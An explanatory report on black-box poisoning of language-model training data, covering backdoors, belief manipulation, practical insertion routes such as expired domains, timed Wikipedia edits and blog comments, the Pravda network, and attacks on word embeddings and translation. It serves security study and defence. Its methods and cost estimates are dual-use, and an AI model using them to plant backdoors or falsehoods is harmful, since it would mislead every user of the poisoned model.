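# Black-box data poisoning of language models: effects on meaning, sentiment and output quality

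## What is a black-box data poisoning attack on a language model?

A data poisoning attack on a language model is an attempt to change how the model behaves by placing text in the data it learns from. The attack is black-box if the attacker can add or alter some of that data but cannot see or change the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output), its gradients (the values used to adjust those numbers during training) or its training code. For example, an attacker might publish web pages in the hope that an AI company will collect them as training data.

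Data poisoning is older than language models. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), the first poisoning attacks came in 2006 and 2008 and targeted software that detected computer worms and spam email. Attackers have much more opportunity to poison language models, because developers need more training text than any staff could read, and strangers wrote most of it.

### How a model is trained, and on whose text

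Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. The model can therefore learn whatever recurs in the text, whether it is grammar, a historical date or a false rumour.

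Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers published all of its data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, computer code, mathematical papers and Wikipedia. Two shorter stages follow, one on 100 billion tokens of selected material and one that prepares the model for long documents. The team cut 238 million PDFs to 108 million using mostly automated checks for language, spam, duplicates, personal information and quality, and nobody read all the documents that remained.

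Commercial developers disclose less about their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. It lists the sources as Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), OpenAI's own web crawler, outside partners, users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, hired professionals, and other models that generated text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, lists similar sources, plus datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face (sites where people share code and data) and chats that users submit through feedback buttons or agree to share.

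A pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so developers put it through post-training. This begins with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. It is called instruction tuning when the examples are requests paired with answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million fine-tuning examples. Of these, 302,406 come from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with a chatbot, and 7,132 come from OpenAssistant, a dataset written by volunteers. Outsiders' text therefore reaches this stage too, and each example makes up a much larger share of the data than it would in pretraining.

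In the next stage, preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one labelled better and one worse, and becomes more likely to give the better kind. People can supply these judgements, but other models now supply many of them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs used for Olmo 3 in which a large model's answer was automatically labelled better than a much smaller model's, and another 125,000 judged by a GPT model. Many pipelines, including Olmo 3's, end with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives automatic scores.

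### Poison, triggers and budgets

Poison is training text that an attacker wrote or altered to change the model's behaviour. Often the attacker wants the change to appear only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, phrase or topic. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only with its trigger. For example, a model might answer cooking questions well but write nonsense when a question contains a particular made-up word.

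A trigger does not have to look unusual. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rare strings, which the attacker must get into the model's input, from ordinary strings that appear there anyway, such as a company's name in a file path. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks whose trigger was a writing style or a sentence structure.

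Other attacks use no trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, describe one called belief manipulation, which makes the model assert a false fact, or favour one product over another, for every user who asks about the subject. These attacks are not always clearly distinct from backdoors. If a model praises one politician whenever the politician's name comes up, the name works as a trigger, even though a user who asks about that politician has done nothing unusual. The practical distinction is whether the behaviour affects a few people whose input contains an odd string or everyone who asks about the subject.

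Poison in fine-tuning data, where each input has an answer or label attached, can also be clean-label or dirty-label. Clean-label poison has correct labels, so a human checker sees nothing wrong, while dirty-label poison has incorrect ones. In a dataset that trains a model to recognise whether film reviews are positive, a warm review of the attacker's chosen film labelled "positive" would be clean-label poison, and a hostile review of the film with the same label would be dirty-label. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) explain in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that the mislabelled review ties the film's name to "positive" more strongly, because nothing else in the text can account for the label, but a checker would easily notice the error. Raw web text has no labels, so the distinction has no exact counterpart in pretraining.

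The poison budget is the amount of poison the attacker places. Researchers state it as a count of documents or examples, or as a share of the training data, and the two can give very different impressions. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an attacker gets 500 web pages of 800 tokens each into a pretraining set of 2 trillion tokens:

500 × 800 = 400,000 poison tokens

400,000 ÷ 2,000,000,000,000 = 0.0000002, or 0.00002%

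That is one token in five million. If the developer doubles the dataset, the share halves while the count stays at 500. Zhang and colleagues mostly assumed a budget of 0.1%, which in this dataset would mean 2 billion tokens, or 2.5 million such pages. Larger datasets therefore protect a model if success depends on the share, but not if it depends on the count. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that it depends on the count. Shares are not always comparable between studies, because some measure them in tokens and others in examples. Poison documents that are shorter than average make up a smaller share of the tokens than of the documents.

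### How much the attacker can see

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, including its training data, architecture and settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to send it questions. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls in between.

White-box access lets a poisoner calculate which poison to use. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes this as a two-level problem. The inner level is ordinary training, which finds the weights that best fit a given dataset. The outer level is a search for the poison that makes those weights behave as the attacker wants. An exact solution would require retraining the model for every candidate poison, so attackers who have the gradients use them to estimate each poison's effect. Black-box attackers have no such estimate for the target model.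 They have varying degrees of access, and three recur in the research.

At the lowest level of access, the attacker can reach only the data. In the strictest version, described by Hu and colleagues, the attacker can add documents to the pretraining data "and nothing more". The attacker does not know the architecture, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the rest of the data, the training settings or how the model will be deployed, and cannot choose where in the training run the added documents appear.

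Some attackers also use a surrogate, a model they control that stands in for the target. Wan and colleagues trained their own instruction-tuned model and used its outputs to choose which examples to plant. The attacker assumes that what works on the surrogate will also work on the target. That assumption was safer for Wan and colleagues, whose surrogate was related to the target, than it would be for an outsider attacking a commercial model of unknown design.

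A fine-tuning service gives an attacker even more control. Some companies let customers upload examples and receive a customised copy of a model without seeing its weights. Souly and colleagues ran part of their work this way, on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The customer chooses the entire fine-tuning set, can query the resulting model, and can try again. NIST even lists public fine-tuning interfaces under "model control", together with openly available weights. The attack is still black-box in the sense used here, because the weights, gradients and code stay hidden. But a success rate obtained this way is weak evidence of what a stranger could achieve by putting poisoned text on a website. The attack also changes only the customised copy, not the model that everyone else uses.

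Published work does not always distinguish between these positions. Fendley and colleagues note that many data poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. They also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning. In model poisoning, which is not a black-box attack, the attacker interferes with the training procedure and hands over a finished, compromised model.

### What poisoning is not

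An attacker can also manipulate a model after training, through the input it receives when answering. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in that input to override those of the developer or user. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in a web page, email or document that the model processes. A related method exploits retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The attacker plants a misleading document where the system will find it.

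Prompt-based attacks don't change the model's weights, so *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) classifies them as transient and poisoning as persistent. If a shop's chatbot repeats a fake review from its database, the shop can fix the problem by deleting the review, but if the review was in the training data, deleting it afterwards does not change the trained model.

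A single attack can involve both poisoned training data and text that the model reads while in use. An attacker might plant a backdoor through the training data and later put its trigger on a web page that the model will read. The page only triggers the behaviour, which the model learned in training.

### Meaning, sentiment and quality

The effects of poisoning on a model's output fall into three groups, based on what a reader would notice. These groups differ from the usual security categories. NIST, for example, sorts attacks by whether they damage a system's integrity, availability or privacy, or enable misuse.

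An attack on meaning changes how the model defines a word or what it states as fact. A poisoned model might explain "vegan" as a diet that includes eggs, or state that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. Researchers usually test such attacks by asking questions that were not in the poisoned data and counting the false answers. Zhang and colleagues instead counted a success whenever the model gave the false statement a higher probability than the true one. This test is precise and requires little compute, but it is lenient because the false statement can be the more probable of the two even if the model would seldom write either.

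Sentiment is how favourably the model describes a subject. A poisoned model may get every fact in a hotel summary right while describing one chain unfavourably. In the older test, which uses classification, Wan and colleagues inserted the trigger phrase into negative texts and measured how often the model labelled them positive. This shows how the model reads a subject, which is not quite the same as how it writes about one. For written answers, researchers have people or another model rate the tone, often on a scale, and compare the ratings with those for an unpoisoned model, because ordinary models are not neutral about everything either.

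Quality covers whether the output is coherent, complete and useful. Attacks on it, known as denial-of-service poisoning, may produce gibberish, endless text or refusals of harmless requests. For gibberish the standard measure is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model that acts as judge. If the judge assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens of a text, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

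A text has a perplexity of 100 if every token had a probability of 1%. Zhang and colleagues classed an answer as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100. Souly and colleagues measured how much perplexity rose when the trigger was present, and treated an increase of more than 50 as noticeable damage. Perplexity doesn't detect other failures, such as needless refusals and cut-off answers. For example, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is fluent English and scores low. These failures need other measures, such as refusal rate, length or accuracy on a task.

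The groups overlap. If a model generates a false claim that one brand of printer uses less ink than another, the claim is factually wrong and also favors a product, so researchers may classify it as an effect on either meaning or sentiment. Similarly, a mistranslation can be classified as a change in meaning or as poor output quality.

### Success, and the need to look normal

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. If 150 of 200 prompts containing the trigger produce gibberish, the rate is 75%. Each study sets its own criterion for success, which can change the rate considerably. For example, Hu and colleagues let the model try each prompt 32 times and count a success if any attempt shows the planted behaviour. Under that rule, a behaviour with a 5% chance per attempt would score about 81% if the attempts are independent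 (1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81). The rule suits a backdoor that needs to fire only once to do harm, but it would exaggerate the success of an attack meant to shape most of a model's answers.

Besides a high success rate, the attacker needs the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent, because developers test models before release and would not release one that wrote gibberish for everyone. Studies of backdoors therefore also report behaviour on inputs without the trigger. Souly and colleagues measure clean accuracy, which is the share of trigger-free inputs on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy, which is the same share for inputs containing a string that resembles the trigger. A backdoor that also activates on similar strings is easier to discover by accident. One that scores well on both measures can pass ordinary testing, because a tester who does not know the trigger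 has almost no chance of typing it.

Belief manipulation doesn't use a trigger, so anyone who asks about the subject may see the planted answer. The attacker has to rely on the subject being narrow enough, or the falsehood plausible enough, that nobody checks.

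## How can an outsider poison a model without seeing inside it?

An outsider has to get text into data that someone else collects, and has to choose that text without testing it on the target model. For years, researchers studied how to choose the text and assumed the attacker could insert it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out how common this assumption was and investigated whether a stranger with little money could alter a training dataset.

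### Expired domains

Some datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, which developers use to train image models, pairs about 400 million image addresses with captions, and anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original websites. Someone who downloads them a year after the list was compiled gets whatever those websites serve by then, which may differ from what the compilers saw. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this difference.

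The simplest way to change what a website serves is to own its domain name. When the holder stops paying for the name, anyone can register it and put new files at the old addresses. The attacker doesn't need to know when a victim will download the dataset, because every later download fetches the new files. Carlini and colleagues ranked lapsed domains by how many images each dollar would buy. For $60 a year, at 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or the same share of a similar dataset called COYO-700M. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled 0.1% of COYO-700M on the day it was released, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly a year it took to compile.

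The team's own attack needed much less than that. On a local copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the data) and trained an image model on the result. They could not edit the captions, so they picked addresses whose captions already named the category they wanted. The model then put the target picture in the wrong category 60% of the time. To check that people still downloaded these datasets, they bought six domains for each one, served only error messages and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

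These prices are for datasets of captioned images, so they are a weaker guide to the cost of poisoning language models. Much of the text that language models learn from comes through Common Crawl, which stores the pages themselves. Someone who buys a domain after a crawl cannot change the stored copy, and the new page is included only if a later crawl collects it.

The image datasets have also become harder to attack. Six of the ten that the team studied now publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that stops matching if the file changes, and the most popular download tool can check it. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper still lacked hashes. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none. One dataset included a lapsed domain with a new owner and new images, but the owner was a domain speculator who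 served advertisements.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But AI developers don't take their text from the live site, because Wikipedia forbids crawlers there and publishes complete copies instead. The English edition is copied on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a bad edit is live when the software copies the page, it stays in that copy even if a volunteer removes it from the site five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

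The attacker therefore has to know when the software will copy a given article. In the period the researchers studied, it went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace over nearly a day, so they could predict the time of the next copy well from earlier ones. Most of their predictions were correct to within about half an hour. They also used 18 months of editing records, in which about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From the predictions and these records, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions tended to be easier targets because their copying schedules were more predictable.

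The paper gives no dollar price for this attack, which requires accounts and time rather than purchases. For ethical reasons, the team made no edits, so they calculated the 6.5% figure rather than measuring it. The calculation ignores limits on how fast one user can edit and bans on abusive addresses, which Carlini and colleagues say would probably keep an attacker below 6.5%. The Wikimedia Foundation's researchers acknowledged the weakness before publication. Carlini and colleagues suggest randomising the order in which articles are copied or adding a delay for review, but they do not report that Wikipedia adopted either.

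Wikipedia has also become a much smaller part of the training data. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 language model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3.

### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues looked instead at the comment sections under articles and blog posts, where strangers can add text to pages they don't own. The attacker needs only software that fills in web forms. To reach a training set, a comment has to clear several hurdles, and the team estimated the odds of each using pages from Common Crawl and the filters from Dolma 3:

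- Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section.
- When software reduced those pages to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments survived.
- Of the pages that got this far, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality.

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the final dataset. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated commenting. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. The same figures imply that the attacker would post about 6,300 comments on pages that have one. But Graf and colleagues posted only on their own test copies of WordPress, a common publishing system, so the estimate doesn't account for the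 moderators, spam filters and login requirements of real websites.

The 250-document target also comes from a different kind of attack. Graf and colleagues tested whether comment-style poison could make a model prefer one brand to its rival, using doses as low as 0.001% of the training tokens. Their largest model has 1.3 billion weights and trained on roughly 52 billion tokens, so the lowest dose was about 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of the length they used. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 8 million pages to place that many. At this dose, the pretrained model gave the favoured brand the higher probability in 63.7% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning on clean data, the difference shrank to 2.3 percentage points.

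Buying advertising space, another way to put text on other people's pages, did not work. Web pages load advertisements by running scripts in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts.

### Datasets, annotators, ratings and uploads

Outsiders can also reach the smaller datasets used in post-training, though these tend to pass through more hands.

Shared instruction datasets such as OpenAssistant and WildChat are the most open route. A contributor needs only the time to write convincing examples, but reviewers may reject them, and developers choose which datasets to use and which parts to keep. In *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors with 40 poisoned examples, 1% of their training set. In Olmo 3's 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, 1% would be 21,000, or about three times as many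 as came from OpenAssistant. A volunteer has little chance of planting that many, but 40 might still be enough if success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset.

An attacker could poison a model by working as a paid annotator, who writes example answers or judges which of two answers is better. The attacker would earn money but would have to get hired, and the employer would know who did the work. The employer can also give the same item to several people and look for judgements that disagree with the rest. A single annotator who slants every answer about one company might stand out, although a colluding group would be harder to detect.

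An attacker who works through user ratings doesn't need to be hired, because any account holder can ask a chatbot a question repeatedly, approve the answers that contain the desired falsehood and reject the others. In one experiment, ratings of this kind were enough to inject new "facts" into a model. Against a commercial model, the attacker has to guess whether a rating will enter training and how much weight it would carry. The developer can also discard ratings from groups of accounts that all rate the same way.

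Fine-tuning services are open to any paying customer. The provider can screen uploads for forbidden content, but a screen for weapon-making instructions will not detect mild praise for a brand. A customer who uploads poison mostly harms their own copy of the model. The more realistic victim is a company that fine-tunes a model on outside material, such as its customers' emails, in which case the attacker is a customer who writes to the company.

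### Poison Fountain and the crawler traps

Some opponents of AI now try to poison training data openly. One project, Poison Fountain, tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect corrupted text, according to Futurism, which drew on reporting by The Register. The Register's source claimed that the project's members work for major US AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the project's release to December 2025. A website owner who joins sets the server to recognise AI crawlers and send them material from Poison Fountain instead of a normal page. The service generates new text or code for each request.

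Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked 322 of these pieces by hand and found invented facts, misused programming functions or broken logic in 68% of them.

The movement also looks small. Data poisoning accounted for only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions mentioned in the Reddit communities where people argue about AI, and the developer wrote more than half of the posts in Poison Fountain's own forum. Some supporters even spare crawlers that follow robots.txt, the file in which site owners ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plug-in for discussion forums, lists the poisoned pages in that file by default, so only crawlers that ignore it will collect the poison.

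Between January and June 2026, the public web archive Common Crawl stored 14 Poison Fountain pages, all from the developer's own address. The researchers found nothing in the archive from an independent website that had announced it was running Poison Fountain. Other programs, called crawler tarpits, waste crawlers' time by trapping them in an endless maze of generated pages. Over the same six months, Common Crawl stored 495 different pages from Nepenthes, a tarpit that had appeared in January 2025.

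Very little of this material is known to have reached a training dataset. The team searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset filtered from Common Crawl, and found one Nepenthes page. The edition they searched ends in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed. AI companies do not publish what their own crawlers collect, so their private datasets may contain more.

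Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on the material, so it is unknown whether any of it changed one. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents all taught the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors vary from page to page, so one page does little to reinforce another, and the 14 archived pages should not be counted as progress towards 250.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. The Decoder reported that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which suggests that human readers are not the main audience.

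Many researchers conclude that the network writes its articles for AI systems to read. The people who coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic wrote more cautiously of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The evidence for intent is mostly circumstantial, because a contractor paid by the article could also produce a huge output with few readers.

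A chatbot can repeat a story from the Pravda network either because it found the story through a web search or because the model learned it in training. The best-known figures come from chatbots that search the web. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots tested on 15 false stories had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard as saying that Pravda was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", a phrase that describes search results better than training data.

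Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. In April 2025 they ran 13 prompts several times each on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

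Almost all the Pravda citations came in response to prompts about obscure details that reputable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues call such subjects data voids and conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found nothing better. This explains the search results well, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, since a propagandist can deliberately invent a story that nobody else has covered. The two audits also can't show what the models had learned in training, because both tested chatbots with web access. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

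According to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, the training data source Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single monthly crawl contains around 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would make up only 0.002% of it. Their share would be larger among pages on a narrower topic, such as Ukrainian politics. Links to Pravda sites have also spread to places that developers tend to trust more. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that some Wikipedia articles cite Pravda sites as sources.

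A page in Common Crawl may still be filtered out before it reaches a model. The developers of *TildeOpen LLM* removed Pravda's domains from their data, and other companies apply their own filters. DFRLab tried to test directly for learning by giving Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model, the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether the model would continue it word for word. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab could not run a useful test on Pravda.

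It tested older propaganda instead. The model reproduced an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost verbatim. The article was about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Many of the archived pages from a Chinese network called Glassbridge were empty because they load their text with a script, as advertisements do, so the model could not have learned from those copies.

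DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", and the RT result does show that propaganda entered one model's training data. But a model that can recite an article when given its first sentence won't necessarily repeat the article's claims when somebody asks about Ukraine, and DFRLab did not test whether it would. The Doppelgänger result is ambiguous too, since a model can learn from a text without memorising it word for word. There is good evidence that Pravda publishes on a mass scale, has a growing presence in a public archive and is cited through live search, but none yet that it changed what a model learned.

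The difference matters because a company can block the sites from a chatbot's search results the same day, but blocking them doesn't change what a model learned in training.

### Choosing the poison without the target

Once attackers have a way in, the simplest method is to write the same association many times, for example a trigger followed by the desired behaviour. Attackers don't need a model to do this. Souly and colleagues used this method to poison models of 600 million to 13 billion weights with 250 documents, and Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in an AI agent without using knowledge of the training recipe.

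Attackers can also have another language model write the poison. They might ask a chatbot to answer ordinary questions with a certain slant, then plant the questions and answers as training examples. This produces fluent, varied text with little effort, and the attacker still doesn't need to know anything about the target model.

A surrogate model lets the attacker choose poison examples more selectively. Wan and colleagues, for example, used one to score candidates. The attack is still black-box as long as the surrogate is a separate model from the target.

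The most demanding method uses gradients. Qiang and colleagues wanted a word that would make a model call any film review positive when added to the end. Their program tries a word, measures how close the model comes to the desired answer, and uses the gradients to find replacements that should bring it closer. It tests a sample of those, keeps the best one and repeats, and it eventually settled on an ordinary English word. The team then added the word to 40 training examples, kept their correct labels and fine-tuned the model.

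Qiang and colleagues call their setting "grey-box" because the attacker reads the victim model's gradients. The attack becomes black-box only if the attacker finds the word using a surrogate model and then uses it against a different model.

They compared their method with simpler ones, each using 40 poisoned examples. The table gives the percentage of negative film reviews that each model still classified as negative when the trigger was present, so a lower number means a more successful attack. The fixed string is a meaningless pair of letters.

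| Target model | No poison | Fixed string | Poison written by another language model | Gradient-optimised word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B | 96.5% | 3.1% | 56.6% | 16.1% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 96.1% | 17.3% | 20.0% | 2.9% |
| Flan-T5-3B | 94.5% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 8.0% |
| Flan-T5-11B | 96.1% | 96.1% | 98.9% | 7.5% |

Qiang and colleagues present the gradient method as the most effective, but on LLaMA2-7B the fixed two-letter string did more damage. On a different task, sorting requests by topic, poison written by another language model slightly outperformed the gradient method on both LLaMA2 models. The gradient method had its clearest advantage on Flan-T5, an older model family from Google, where the fixed string and the machine-written poison had almost no effect on film reviews.

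The Flan-T5 rows are discouraging for an attacker with no access to the target. The same two letters nearly destroyed one model's ability to recognise a negative review and had no effect on another's, and an outsider can't know in advance which kind of model the target is. More poisoned examples might have closed the gap, but this comparison used 40 throughout.

The paper also gives some evidence that poison optimised on one model can work on another. The team found the trigger word on LLaMA2-7B and reused it on LLaMA2-13B, where it worked even better. The word also worked when moved from one collection of film reviews to another. But the two LLaMA2 models come from the same developer and family, and the paper does not report moving a word between LLaMA2 and Flan-T5 in either direction. An attacker who optimises poison on a freely available model for use against a commercial one needs it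 to work across a much bigger difference between models. Phantom Transfer, an attack on sentiment, has worked across model families, but it uses training examples rather than a single optimised word.

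## How can poisoning change what words mean and what a model states as fact?

At the smallest scale, a poisoner can change the meaning of a single word by making software treat it as similar to unrelated words. Larger attacks can make a translation system get a phrase wrong or a chatbot state a chosen claim as fact. In each case, the attacker's text competes with ordinary text about the same word or subject, so new and rare words are much easier to redefine than common ones.

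### Words as positions

Older language software stored the meanings of words as embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often 100 or 300 long, that places a word in a space where related words are close together. Programs such as GloVe and Word2vec learn these positions from a large body of text, called a corpus, based on which words occur near each other.

Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Humpty Dumpty*, showed that someone who can add text to the training corpus can largely choose a word's position in the embedding space. They distinguish two kinds of proximity between words. "Polar" and "bear" have first-order proximity because they often occur side by side. "Horrible" and "terrible" seldom do, but they have second-order proximity because they occur among the same other words. In GloVe embeddings trained on Wikipedia, "terrible" was one of the three nearest neighbours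 of "horrible", although it ranked only 3,675th by first-order proximity.

A toy example shows that second-order proximity is useful to an attacker. The table gives invented counts of how often "coffee" and "gravel" appear near each of four other words.

| | cup | drink | road | truck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| coffee | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| gravel | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is calculated by multiplying the two rows entry by entry, adding up the results and dividing the sum by the lengths of both rows. Each row here has a length of 10 (the square root of 64 + 36). "Coffee" and "gravel" share no neighbours, so their similarity is 0.

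Now suppose the attacker adds text in which "gravel" appears near "cup" 8 times and near "drink" 6 times. Its row becomes 8, 6, 6, 8, with a length of about 14.1:

(8 × 8 + 6 × 6) ÷ (10 × 14.1) ≈ 0.71

The added text doesn't have to mention coffee. Doubling the additions raises the similarity only to 0.89, because the old associations with roads and trucks remain. An invented word has no old associations, so its similarity to "coffee" reaches 0.99 after it appears once near "cup" and once near "drink".

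Schuster and colleagues needed a more careful formula, because raw counts give too much weight to common words. They replaced each count with

M(u, v) = max(log C(u, v) − B(u) − B(v), 0)

where C(u, v) is the number of times words u and v occur near each other, with closer occurrences counting for more, and B is a correction that is larger for common words. Their estimate of how close two words will end up is an average of two parts. One is M for the pair, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the other is the cosine similarity of the two words' rows in the table of M values. Across 250,000 pairs of words, the estimate had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual similarities in GloVe. That is only moderate, but the attacker needs something slightly different, namely that raising the estimate also raises the similarity.

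With this formula, the attacker doesn't have to train a new embedding for every candidate poison. A program repeatedly looks for the extra co-occurrences that raise the estimate most per piece of added text, then turns them into sequences of up to 11 words. Some sequences contain only the two words to be linked, and others surround the attacked word with ten useful neighbours. The search takes a few minutes.

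### What happens when a word moves

An attacker might want to make one word a near neighbour of another, or to move a word from one cluster to another. Schuster and colleagues tried the first on 100 random pairs of fairly common words, using all of English Wikipedia as the corpus and adding at most 1,250 sequences for each pair. In GloVe, the median rank of one word among the other's neighbours rose from 192,073, about halfway down the dictionary, to 2. In a version of Word2vec, it rose from 182,550 to 37.

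The attack also worked without full knowledge of the target. An attacker who had only a random tenth of Wikipedia did as well as one who had all of it. Poison calculated for GloVe had a much weaker effect on Word2vec, but it still moved the median rank a long way, to 152.

The change then affects any software that uses the embedding. Some résumé search engines expand a query by adding the nearest neighbours of its words. Schuster and colleagues added a different made-up string to each test résumé, as an applicant might add an odd username, and poisoned Wikipedia so that the string became a neighbour of a term such as "iOS" or "devops". When the engine expanded each query word with one neighbour, the résumé's median rank in a search for that term improved from 88 to 1. The attack took a few hundred sequences in most cases.

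The team moved words between clusters in an attack on software that finds company names in tweets, pushing about 65 company names towards place names. After the attack, the software recognised 6 of them as companies, down from 12, and mistook 19 for places, up from 4. In a third experiment, the team gave an invented English word the position of a real one, and a word-by-word translation program often gave both the same translation. Among the real words that the program translated correctly, the attack succeeded for 72% in Spanish, 58% in Italian and 51% in German, although the poison was all in English.

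These results do not carry over directly to today's language models. GloVe gives "bank" the same list of numbers whether the text is about money or rivers. A modern model also starts with a fixed list of numbers for each token, but then adjusts them to fit the surrounding text. Schuster and colleagues deliberately did not study these context-dependent embeddings. Their formula approximates what GloVe and Word2vec optimise, but no comparable formula predicts what a modern model will write from counts of neighbouring words. An attacker who wants a chatbot to misdefine a word therefore has to teach it whole sentences.

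### Mistranslated phrases

Machine translation is convenient for testing sentence-level poisoning because the correct output is known. Translation systems learn from sentences paired with their translations, called parallel data. In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) took genuine pairs and changed a word or two of the English, leaving the German unchanged, to make German-to-English systems translate the German for "immigrants" as "illegal immigrants" and the German for "help refugees" as "stop refugees".

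The researchers first checked whether the altered pairs could get into training data. Developers collect parallel data with software that finds matching sentences on bilingual websites and discards poor matches. They inserted poison into downloaded copies of news pages from the UN refugee agency and ran one of these programs on them with a strict quality setting. Because a sentence with one wrong word still looks like a good translation, the program accepted 35.2% of the poisoned pairs, compared with 42.3% of unaltered ones.

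In a small training set of about 197,000 pairs with no correct translation of "help refugees", 16 poisoned pairs were enough to make the model produce the planted translation more than 60% of the time. For "immigrants", reaching an 80% success rate took about twice as much poison when the set also contained 16 correct examples. The ratio of poisoned to correct examples was not the only factor, because with equal numbers of each, the attack succeeded more often as both numbers grew.

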